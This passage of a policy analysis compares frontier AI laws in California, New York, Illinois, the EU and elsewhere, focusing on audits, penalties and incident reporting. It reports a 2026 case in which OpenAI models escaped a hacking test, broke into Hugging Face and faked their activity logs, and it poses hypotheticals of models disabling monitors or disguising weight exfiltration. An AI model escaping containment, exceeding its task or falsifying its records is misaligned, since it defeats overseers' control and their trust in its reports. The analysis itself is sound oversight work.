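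Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would be the simplest fix, but it would also cover older and weaker models and would need revising again. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, takes a more promising approach. According to CSIS, it would cover models that cost more than $5 million in computing to develop, if the developer had spent over $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months. That would probably cover the Claude models that the 10^26 threshold misses, while exempting a small company that trains one $6 million model. The bill was not close to passing when CSIS reviewed it.

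### Who checks

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, and the Attorney General can sue. SB 53 gives neither a new power to inspect a developer or demand its records. They have to rely mainly on what developers publish and submit, on tips from the public, and on employees who come forward.

New York has assigned oversight to a new office within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts. Developers share the office's costs. The office can write rules and may consider requiring developers to provide more safety information,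 so it could tighten the requirements without new legislation. The act contains no whistleblower protections, because legislators removed them from an earlier version.

Illinois has a similar registration system, but developers must renew their filings every year instead of every two. Both states will publish the names of the developers that file, starting in 2027. Since training compute is mostly secret, these lists will be the first official record of which companies accept that they are covered.

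The European Commission has considerably stronger powers than any in the state laws. It can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

### Illinois's mandatory audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires a third party to check a developer's compliance. CSIS found that an early version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party evaluation until fierce opposition led to the removal of that requirement, and that a similar one was added to California's SB 53 in July 2025 but removed before the final text.

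A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

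The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

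The audit tests whether a developer complies with the act, not whether its models are safe. A developer whose framework promises only modest precautions can pass by taking them. The audit also covers only section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal risk summaries and false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, so an auditor would look at the developer's procedure for identifying incidents, which the framework has to describe, but would not have to check whether the developer had reported every incident on time.

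Officials may see less than the auditor does because, even when they request access to the report, the developer can redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Yet the Illinois General Assembly also exempted unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that it expected officials to obtain some. A drafter copying this system should state explicitly that the regulator gets the full report.

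Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. The firm suggests that specialists in fields such as cybersecurity auditing could acquire the expertise by 2028. Auditors will also want developers to rehire them the next year, a familiar problem in financial auditing that the ban on results-based fees only partly addresses.

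Despite these weaknesses, the audits could make enforcement much easier. All three states can penalize a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, but California's Attorney General has to discover the failure first. In Illinois, the Attorney General will receive a signed annual report describing any material deviations, unless the developer redacts them.

### What a violation could cost

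Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the Attorney General would have to prove 600 violations, and win the maximum for each, to reach the same amount.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of $20 billion turnover |
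|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York or Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% |

These are upper limits, and the Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so the practical difference could be much smaller. It also depends on how courts count violations. Leaving a required summary out of ten transparency reports is plausibly ten violations, but SB 53 does not specify whether a developer that ignores its own framework for 100 days has committed one violation or a hundred. New York and Illinois set a daily penalty only for registration problems, and at $1,000 a day it comes to just $365,000 a year.

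Still, $1 million will not deter a company of this size if compliance would delay a major release. The state laws depend much more on the embarrassment of a public lawsuit and on how investors and customers react to it. Their penalty sections provide only for monetary penalties, not for orders to suspend a model. New York and Illinois also expressly rule out a private right of action, and in California only the Attorney General can recover the penalty.

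### The federal government and preemption

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can therefore preempt state AI laws, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

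The Trump administration has continued to pursue the same aim by other means. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended steering some federal funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on funding for states with "onerous" ones. To block a state law, the task force has to persuade a judge that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. New York's law requires a link to the state, which may help it withstand the argument that one state is regulating business across the whole country. SB 53 looks more vulnerable to that argument.

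In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI law, which CSIS describes as a light-touch framework that would preempt existing and future state laws.

The next month, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then said the administration was studying an order requiring developers to prove such models safe before release. But Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, left early access voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, has pre-release agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

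The federal government can act more forcefully when it has an existing statute to rely on. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing two models, Mythos and Fable. The controls did not create general safety duties for developers.

All three state laws include provisions for future federal rules. In California and New York, officials may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois lets a federal standard replace its whole act if the standard requires comparable incident reports and independent audits. Executive Order 14409 could not meet that condition because its access scheme is voluntary.

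By mid-July 2026 Congress had not enacted a federal frontier AI law. CSIS wrote that parts of the state laws were inspiring a possible federal bill, and Latham & Watkins treated a binding federal framework as something the administration might adopt later. The effect of a federal law would depend as much on the wording of any preemption clause as on the duties it imposed. If Congress preempted the state laws and kept pre-release access voluntary, American frontier developers would have fewer binding duties at home than in Europe.

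## Incident reporting duties and what triggers them

Companies reported under Biden's order on the government's schedule, whether or not anything had gone wrong, while an incident report is triggered by an event. If a model switches off its own monitoring on 3 January, an incident law can require the developer to tell officials within days. The quarterly questionnaire that Commerce proposed might not have arrived until April and might not have covered monitoring.

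An incident reporting duty is also easier to avoid than a quarterly one, because its wording leaves room to dispute whether it has been triggered. The company with the most to lose from reporting an event usually decides whether it counts as an incident. California, New York and Illinois define incidents so narrowly that a developer would normally have nothing to report if criminals obtained its model weights.

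### The case for compulsory reports

Developers understand their models and the risks much better than governments do, and they have good reason to keep quiet about a serious failure. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a reporting duty narrows this gap in knowledge. They think it is especially useful while people still disagree about how dangerous AI is, because real incidents can settle some of those disagreements and prepare governments for later incidents. They wrote shortly after OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

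Companies sometimes volunteer this information. OpenAI published a summary of the July intrusion. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company had disclosed six more incidents and was introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. But Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that volunteers details attracts more scrutiny than a competitor that says nothing. Requiring every company to report removes that disadvantage.

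California's legislators gave a similar reason in SB 53's opening findings, writing that timely reports keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and help them respond if dangerous new capabilities appear (reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). That describes an early warning system, but the law mostly requires reports after people have died or been injured.

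### Actual harm or near misses

All three states define a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

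The second category has an extremely high threshold. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government. Arnold and Llerena observe that the government would learn little from a report of an event on this scale.

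The first and third categories require only one injury, but it must be physical. Gluck's comparison of the California and New York laws includes loss of property in the third category, but the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly list only death and bodily injury. If a model escaped and wiped a hospital's billing records, causing $20 million in damage but no injuries, the third category would not apply.

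Only the fourth category can apply before anyone comes to harm, and it requires several conditions to be met together. Deception is hard to establish in a machine. A model that openly deletes a log file because the file is slowing its task has subverted monitoring but may not have deceived anyone. The exception for evaluations is sensible, since developers run tests that try to provoke deception and would otherwise have to report every time a test succeeded. The exception does not cover deception that turns up unexpectedly in a test of something else, such as coding ability.

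The last condition causes the most trouble because a developer may have to investigate for weeks to know whether an event demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and reasonable experts could still disagree. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires developers to determine whether the risk has increased before they report, when the report is meant to help determine that.

Lawmakers could require reports of near misses instead. These happen more often than disasters, and officials can act on them before a disaster occurs. In aviation, NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 in which pilots and air traffic controllers report close calls, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

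The main argument against requiring companies to report near misses is that the category has no clear limit. AI models make mistakes constantly, and a small state office could be overwhelmed by trivial reports. Vague terms also take a long time to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, a federal law on hacking incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the incidents that companies had to report still had no settled definition.

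Arnold and Llerena propose broader triggers for reports that take less work. If a report takes an hour to write, the law can require one after any unexpected event that reveals advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, or a failure of safety or security. Reports that take weeks can have narrowly defined triggers. Arnold and Llerena would also require reports of model theft and loss of control, even when no harm follows.

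People would still argue over what counts as "unexpected" or "advanced." A list of events that an engineer can recognize without legal advice would probably work better: someone outside the company obtained the weights, a model reached a network it had no permission to use, or a model disabled a safety monitor. The RAISE Act came close to this as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a safety incident included an event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorized access to the weights or a critical failure of technical controls. The 2026 amendments replaced this definition with California's.

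### How soon, and to whom

A short deadline lets officials warn other potential victims and preserve evidence. But it also takes time from the people trying to contain the problem, and early reports often have mistakes.

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, counted from the day the developer discovers it, according to the statutory text reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack. An analysis for the California State Assembly incorrectly describes the period as 15 days from the incident itself. Under that reading, a developer that took a month to notice an incident would already have missed the deadline.

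The RAISE Act's reporting section, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The period runs either from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The "or" is unfortunate because a company that had strong evidence on Monday but reached its formal conclusion on Friday could claim that the 72 hours began on Friday. The regulator would reply that the reasonable-belief test exists to prevent such a delay.

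Section 15 of the Illinois act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one occurred, though published summaries disagree about the deadline. The deadline does not depend on a formal determination, so the Illinois wording is the clearest of the three.

All three laws also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This rule covers only events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so it can fail to give the early warning that the rest of the system lacks. Suppose a terrorist group steals a model's weights and announces that it will use them to attack a water plant. The theft is not a critical safety incident until someone gets hurt, so the 24-hour rule does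 not apply before then. A drafter could fix this by applying the rule to any safety or security failure that creates such a risk.

Each of these reporting deadlines depends on when the developer learns of an incident. OpenAI says it learned of the July 2026 intrusion from Hugging Face, days after the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report, and may never have to. The laws could instead count from the day a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the incident, but regulators would then have to define reasonable care.

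Arnold and Llerena favor splitting the report in two when reporting quickly would interfere with containing the incident. The developer would send a brief notice immediately and the details after the emergency, or earlier if officials ask. For many events, they consider a relaxed timetable acceptable as long as the information eventually arrives.

As of July 2025, SB 53 would have required developers to send incident reports to the Attorney General, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law has them report to the Office of Emergency Services. A prosecutor can sue over any violation a report reveals, so developers may have lawyers write the reports and disclose as little as possible. An emergency office seems less threatening and can coordinate a response, but it may not employ anyone who can judge whether a model's behavior is alarming.

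In New York, reports go to the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider forwarding them to the Attorney General. In Illinois, the emergency agency and the Attorney General both receive every report directly. This is simple, but developers might be more candid if reports went to a recipient separate from the Attorney General.

Arnold and Llerena would prefer the federal government to see the most serious reports, because states usually lack the resources and expertise to deal with national security threats. All three laws permit states to forward incident reports to the federal government, but none requires it.

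### What a report contains and who may read it

Incident reports require little information. Developers must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The official reporting form must also record whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Illinois includes that item in its instructions for the form but omits it from the sentence listing what developers must disclose, which looks like an oversight.

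A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report but does not have to. A company could report on the third day that a model had evaded a monitor, discover on the tenth day that the model had been doing so for months, and keep that discovery to itself. Changing "may" to "shall" would be one of the easiest improvements any of the three states could make.

Short reports are easier to finish within a 72-hour deadline, but officials could learn very little from them. Arnold and Llerena list what they would want to know about a model that escapes from a test, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the model had, and whether its safeguards differed from those of public models. They would also ask how the company detected the escape and how long that took, whether it had seen similar behavior before, and how soon it warned the people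 affected. Depending on the answers, the same escape could be minor or very worrying.

New York's AI office could ask for some of this through its rulemaking power, which covers "post-critical safety incident information", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). The office could therefore demand a second, fuller report a month after the first. California's emergency office has no comparable power over the content of incident reports.

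In all three states, incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Developers will be more forthcoming if they know that competitors and journalists cannot read their reports, and a detailed account of a security hole could help the next attacker. But most people with the expertise to interpret an AI incident work outside government, and they cannot get the reports through records requests. Arnold and Llerena note that researchers, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, quickly identified important questions about the July intrusion because OpenAI had published something about it.

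After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A law firm's summary of the report, Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, mentions a public registry of AI incidents similar to those used in aviation and pharmaceuticals. SB 53 provides for a less open system, an annual report of anonymized and aggregated information starting in 2027. New York's equivalent starts in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

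Developers will be hard to keep anonymous when only a handful of companies train models above 10^26 operations. If the annual report mentions one incident involving a model's deception, readers will be able to narrow the source to three or four companies, and officials may respond by removing the details that make the report useful. It would be better to publish a short account of each incident after perhaps six months, once the developer has fixed the problem.

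### The power to investigate

A reporting duty works poorly if nobody can check the reports or look for missing ones. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance.

California's Attorney General still has general investigative powers that do not depend on SB 53. In September 2026 he subpoenaed OpenAI over AI incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But a subpoena is slow, and it helps only when officials already know that something has happened. None of the three laws requires developers to preserve their logs after an incident, so routine deletion could destroy some of the evidence.

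Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers because nobody can predict which facts will matter. But engineers may become less frank if their answers can lead to a penalty. American aviation handles this by having the National Transportation Safety Board investigate accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration enforce the rules. Plaintiffs also cannot use the board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. A state with three or four frontier developers could hardly justify a separate board, but it could keep its incident investigators apart from its prosecutors and limit how prosecutors use what engineers tell investigators.

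### Serious incidents in Europe, and the rules in South Korea and China

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

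The EU definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, but it covers far more harm than the American one. Suppose a model tells a user to take a dangerous dose of medicine and the user dies. This could well be a serious incident in the EU, but it fits none of the four American categories, because nobody stole the weights, the developer did not lose control and only one person died.

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns this into deadlines for the companies that have signed it:

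- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties

Developers have more time to report a death than an infrastructure disruption such as a power cut, probably because a disruption can spread within hours, while it often takes longer to work out whether a model contributed to someone's death. Each reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

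The Code also expects much fuller reports than the American laws do. The first report describes the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. Updates follow at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The developer should include any pattern of near misses that seems connected to the incident, but a near miss alone does not trigger a report.

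OpenAI told the EU AI Office about the July intrusion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the act required this report but may not cover similar incidents in future.

South Korea has a weaker rule. Its AI Basic Act requires developers of models above the 10^26 threshold to maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the science ministry the results of their safety measures. The act sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident. In effect, it requires periodic reports, as Biden's order did, and adds a duty to prepare for incidents.

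China's 2023 measures on generative AI focus mainly on content. A provider that discovers illegal output, or a user breaking the law with its service, must take action and report it to the authorities. Hacking falls under general cybersecurity rules, which since November 2025 have required most network operators to report incidents above a certain severity within four hours. That is the shortest deadline in any of these systems, although officials wrote it for network failures and data breaches, not AI in particular.

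### A theft in which nobody gets hurt

Suppose hackers copy the weights of an unreleased frontier model from a large developer in San Francisco. The developer's security team confirms the theft on a Monday. The hackers make no threats, and nobody gets hurt.

California's first category covers taking model weights without authorization, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. Neither has resulted here, so the category does not apply.

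The second category does not cover this theft, even if the developer values the weights at several billion dollars. Its $1 billion threshold applies only to losses from an incident in which the model helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evades control, and here people stole the weights. A collapse in the company's share price would not count toward the threshold either, because a loss in the value of equity does not count as property damage.

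The theft doesn't fit the third category because nobody was injured, even if a court accepted that a developer loses control of a model when criminals have a copy. It doesn't fit the fourth because the model deceived nobody. The company therefore has no duty to report the theft to California as a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so it would have no such duty there after January 2027 either.

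If the thieves used the model six months later to injure someone, the first category would apply. The company would have to report within 15 days or 72 hours of discovering the connection. It might never discover the connection, because the stolen copy would be running on machines it cannot monitor. By then the government would have lost six months it could have spent searching for the copy or warning likely targets.

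If the model had copied its own weights to an outside server and disguised the transfer as a routine backup, it would have used deception to get around its developer's controls. That would probably be a critical safety incident under the fourth category, provided the company accepts that it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under New York's original RAISE Act, unauthorized access to model weights could by itself count as a safety incident. The superseded text, also on Counsel Stack, required a report to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours. The company could still have argued that this theft did not suggest a risk of critical harm, but that would have been difficult for a frontier model.

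In the EU, a company that had signed the Code would have five days to report the theft of a model's weights. A company that had not signed could argue that it need not report the theft, because the act's definition of a serious incident lists only harms and the theft has not yet caused any. The AI Office might reply that losing the weights is itself serious harm to property. This dispute could arise in practice, since Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

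| Law | Ordinary deadline | Recipient | Must the developer report the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| New York RAISE Act, before amendment | 72 hours from learning of the incident or from reasonable belief | Attorney General and homeland security division | Probably |
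| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency agency and Attorney General | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | Yes, within 5 days, if it signed the Code; arguable otherwise |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | None for single incidents | Science ministry receives results of safety measures | No, though general network security law may require it |
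| China | 4 hours for most operators under cybersecurity rules | Cyberspace authorities | Probably, if the theft is severe enough |

Other American laws might require the company to tell investors or customers. If it is listed on a stock exchange, it must disclose the theft within four business days of deciding that the theft is material to investors. If the hackers also took customers' personal data, state breach laws would require the company to notify those customers. Neither duty is meant to alert safety officials that an outsider has a dangerous model.

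### Reports filed so far

California's reporting system has been open since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers and members of the public can file confidential reports through the state's portal, which is described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state has not published a count of critical safety incidents. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the register does not yet list it as filed.

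In the best-known test of the definition so far, California said the July 2026 intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The first annual report could therefore contain very few incidents or none. Because the definition leaves out so much, that would be weak evidence that frontier models are safe.

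New York opened its developer registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The public will be able to report incidents there once the law takes effect.

Incident reports from the public may give officials more work than those from developers. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) advise California to decide early how to triage incident information, which they count among the initial choices that will shape the state's oversight for years. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

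The statutes require officials to review incident reports from developers and allow them to review reports from the public. This sorts reports only roughly. A report from the public could easily be more urgent, because victims sometimes notice an attack before the developer does. Sorting by content would make more sense. Staff could look first for ongoing danger, then for weaknesses that other developers probably share, and set aside complaints about rude or inaccurate chatbots.

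In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which asked state agencies for recommendations on expanded incident reporting and other measures, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. The recommendations, released on 18 November, include expanding incident reports and giving the state authority to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Changing the definition of a critical safety incident would require a new statute. California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so a wider definition is unlikely to apply before 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make the bill urgent.

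## The July 2026 OpenAI intrusion tested against each law

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody was physically hurt, and no American law clearly required OpenAI to report the intrusion. The EU AI Act probably did, although lawyers disagree about whether its research exemption applies.

### What the two companies disclosed

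Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, which had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents ran on its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking to measure the models' full ability. A week later, it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype "never intended for public release" and that OpenAI had since deactivated it.

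In late August, two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the investigators found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed something irregular as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

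Reporting deadlines run from discovery, so it matters when OpenAI found out. In its July post, OpenAI said its own security team discovered the activity, but according to the California Attorney General's complaint, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Under a law with a low enough threshold, whatever OpenAI noticed in May might have required a separate report, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

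### The 2023 order, had it survived

The order's duties did not depend on release, so they would have applied to both the research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol if each took more than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders can't easily check whether they did, and the same uncertainty applies to SB 1047 and the three state laws. This analysis assumes that both models exceeded the threshold.

Companies had to report red-team results, including tests of hacking ability, so OpenAI would have had to report how the models performed. It could hardly have described those results accurately without mentioning the break-in, since the models attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers.

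But the order did not require companies to report within a set time after an incident. Under the quarterly system that Commerce proposed, OpenAI's report might have arrived months after officials read about the attack on Hugging Face's website. Officials also could not have used the order to make OpenAI secure its test environment.

The order might have been more useful before July, because officials who knew about the prototype could have asked about OpenAI's test environments while there was still time to improve them.

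### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because there were several ways to trigger the bill. The text the legislature passed in August 2024 largely supports his view.

SB 1047 gave a developer 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General. The bill defined such an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways. Critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused by either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or serious crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight.

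Two of the four ways fit the July intrusion. One was a model autonomously doing something no user had requested. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The company might have replied that the models were still pursuing their assigned task, but by unexpected means. The other was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and a test environment that fails to contain the models inside it is a clear example.

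The bill did not require deception or an injury, and its definition of an incident had no exception for evaluations. OpenAI's best argument would have been that the intrusion revealed an existing danger without increasing it, or that copying some internal data falls far short of $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. The Attorney General could have answered that the company had just lost control of models able to attack strangers unprompted. Wiener is probably right, but a court could have disagreed.

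It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The bill barred developers from using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it exempted training and reasonable evaluation, so OpenAI could probably have run the same test. The kill switch it required would have helped only once someone noticed a problem. The annual audits might have done more. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the bill would have let California start setting up mandatory audits and would have required companies to take further measures against loss of control.

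Eight members of Congress from California had urged Newsom to veto the bill, calling the risks it addressed hypothetical. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said after the attack that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level, which is reasonable, but Congress had passed no such law in the two years since.

### The definition in the three state laws

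Only California's law was in force in July, but much the same analysis would apply to a similar event in New York or Illinois once their laws take effect.

Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but the loss-of-control category did not apply because nobody was physically injured. Nobody had stolen the models' weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

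The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in July and found each one uncertain.

They thought the models might have used deceptive techniques, since the models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information. But the models might have just used every available means to solve the task, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide what they did. The finding about faked logs has since made the case for deception much stronger, because false records of an agent's actions mislead anyone who relies on them, and OpenAI's monitoring depended on such records being accurate.

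The definition also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, so a hacking test does not fall under the exception just because deception happened during it. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exception when it reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

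Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition, that the incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The intrusion caused no injuries and limited financial harm, so it was far from an event that kills more than 50 people. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities also increases what it could do if it went wrong. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames incidents like this one on faulty test environments, which companies could have prevented by following years-old cybersecurity standards. On that view, the intrusion is better evidence about OpenAI's security than about any new danger from its models.

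OpenAI's own statements would make it hard to persuade a court that the company had learned nothing important about the chance of a much worse attack. It called the July 2026 intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote that the incident showed theoretical hacking capabilities applying in the real world. The statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks under catastrophic risk.

California officials nonetheless sided with the narrow reading. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

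OpenAI's own frontier models carried out the attack, which distinguishes it from an ordinary breach at an AI company. The office is right that a state AI regulator does not need to hear about every phishing email at OpenAI, but a law could require reports of attacks by models and still exclude routine breaches.

Snow's opinion does not bind a court, and the Attorney General could argue that the faked logs required a report. But penalizing OpenAI would be awkward when the office that receives the reports had said publicly that none was due. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

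New York's original RAISE Act would probably have required a report, because OpenAI's technical controls had failed so badly.

### The EU AI Act and its research exemption

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the EU AI Act required OpenAI's report to the AI Office. Such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the Commission guidance described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

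The event first has to qualify as a serious incident. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. The theft of confidential data might count as serious harm to property. It might also breach rules that protect fundamental rights if the data included personal information, but when Hugging Face published its disclosure, it was still checking whether customers' data was affected. The question is easier to settle because OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately.

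The act may not have applied to the test at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the European think tank cep, argues that this exemption probably puts the intrusion outside the reporting rules. It adds that the reporting duty in Article 55 is itself tied to market access.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were debating how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. The act defines real-world testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to collect data. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

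The AI Office has a better argument. The exemption covers research and testing, and breaking into an unrelated company was not part of what OpenAI had set out to test. If the exemption still applied after the models left the test environment, a developer could cause any amount of damage to outsiders and have no obligations to the AI Office, as long as the damage began in a test.

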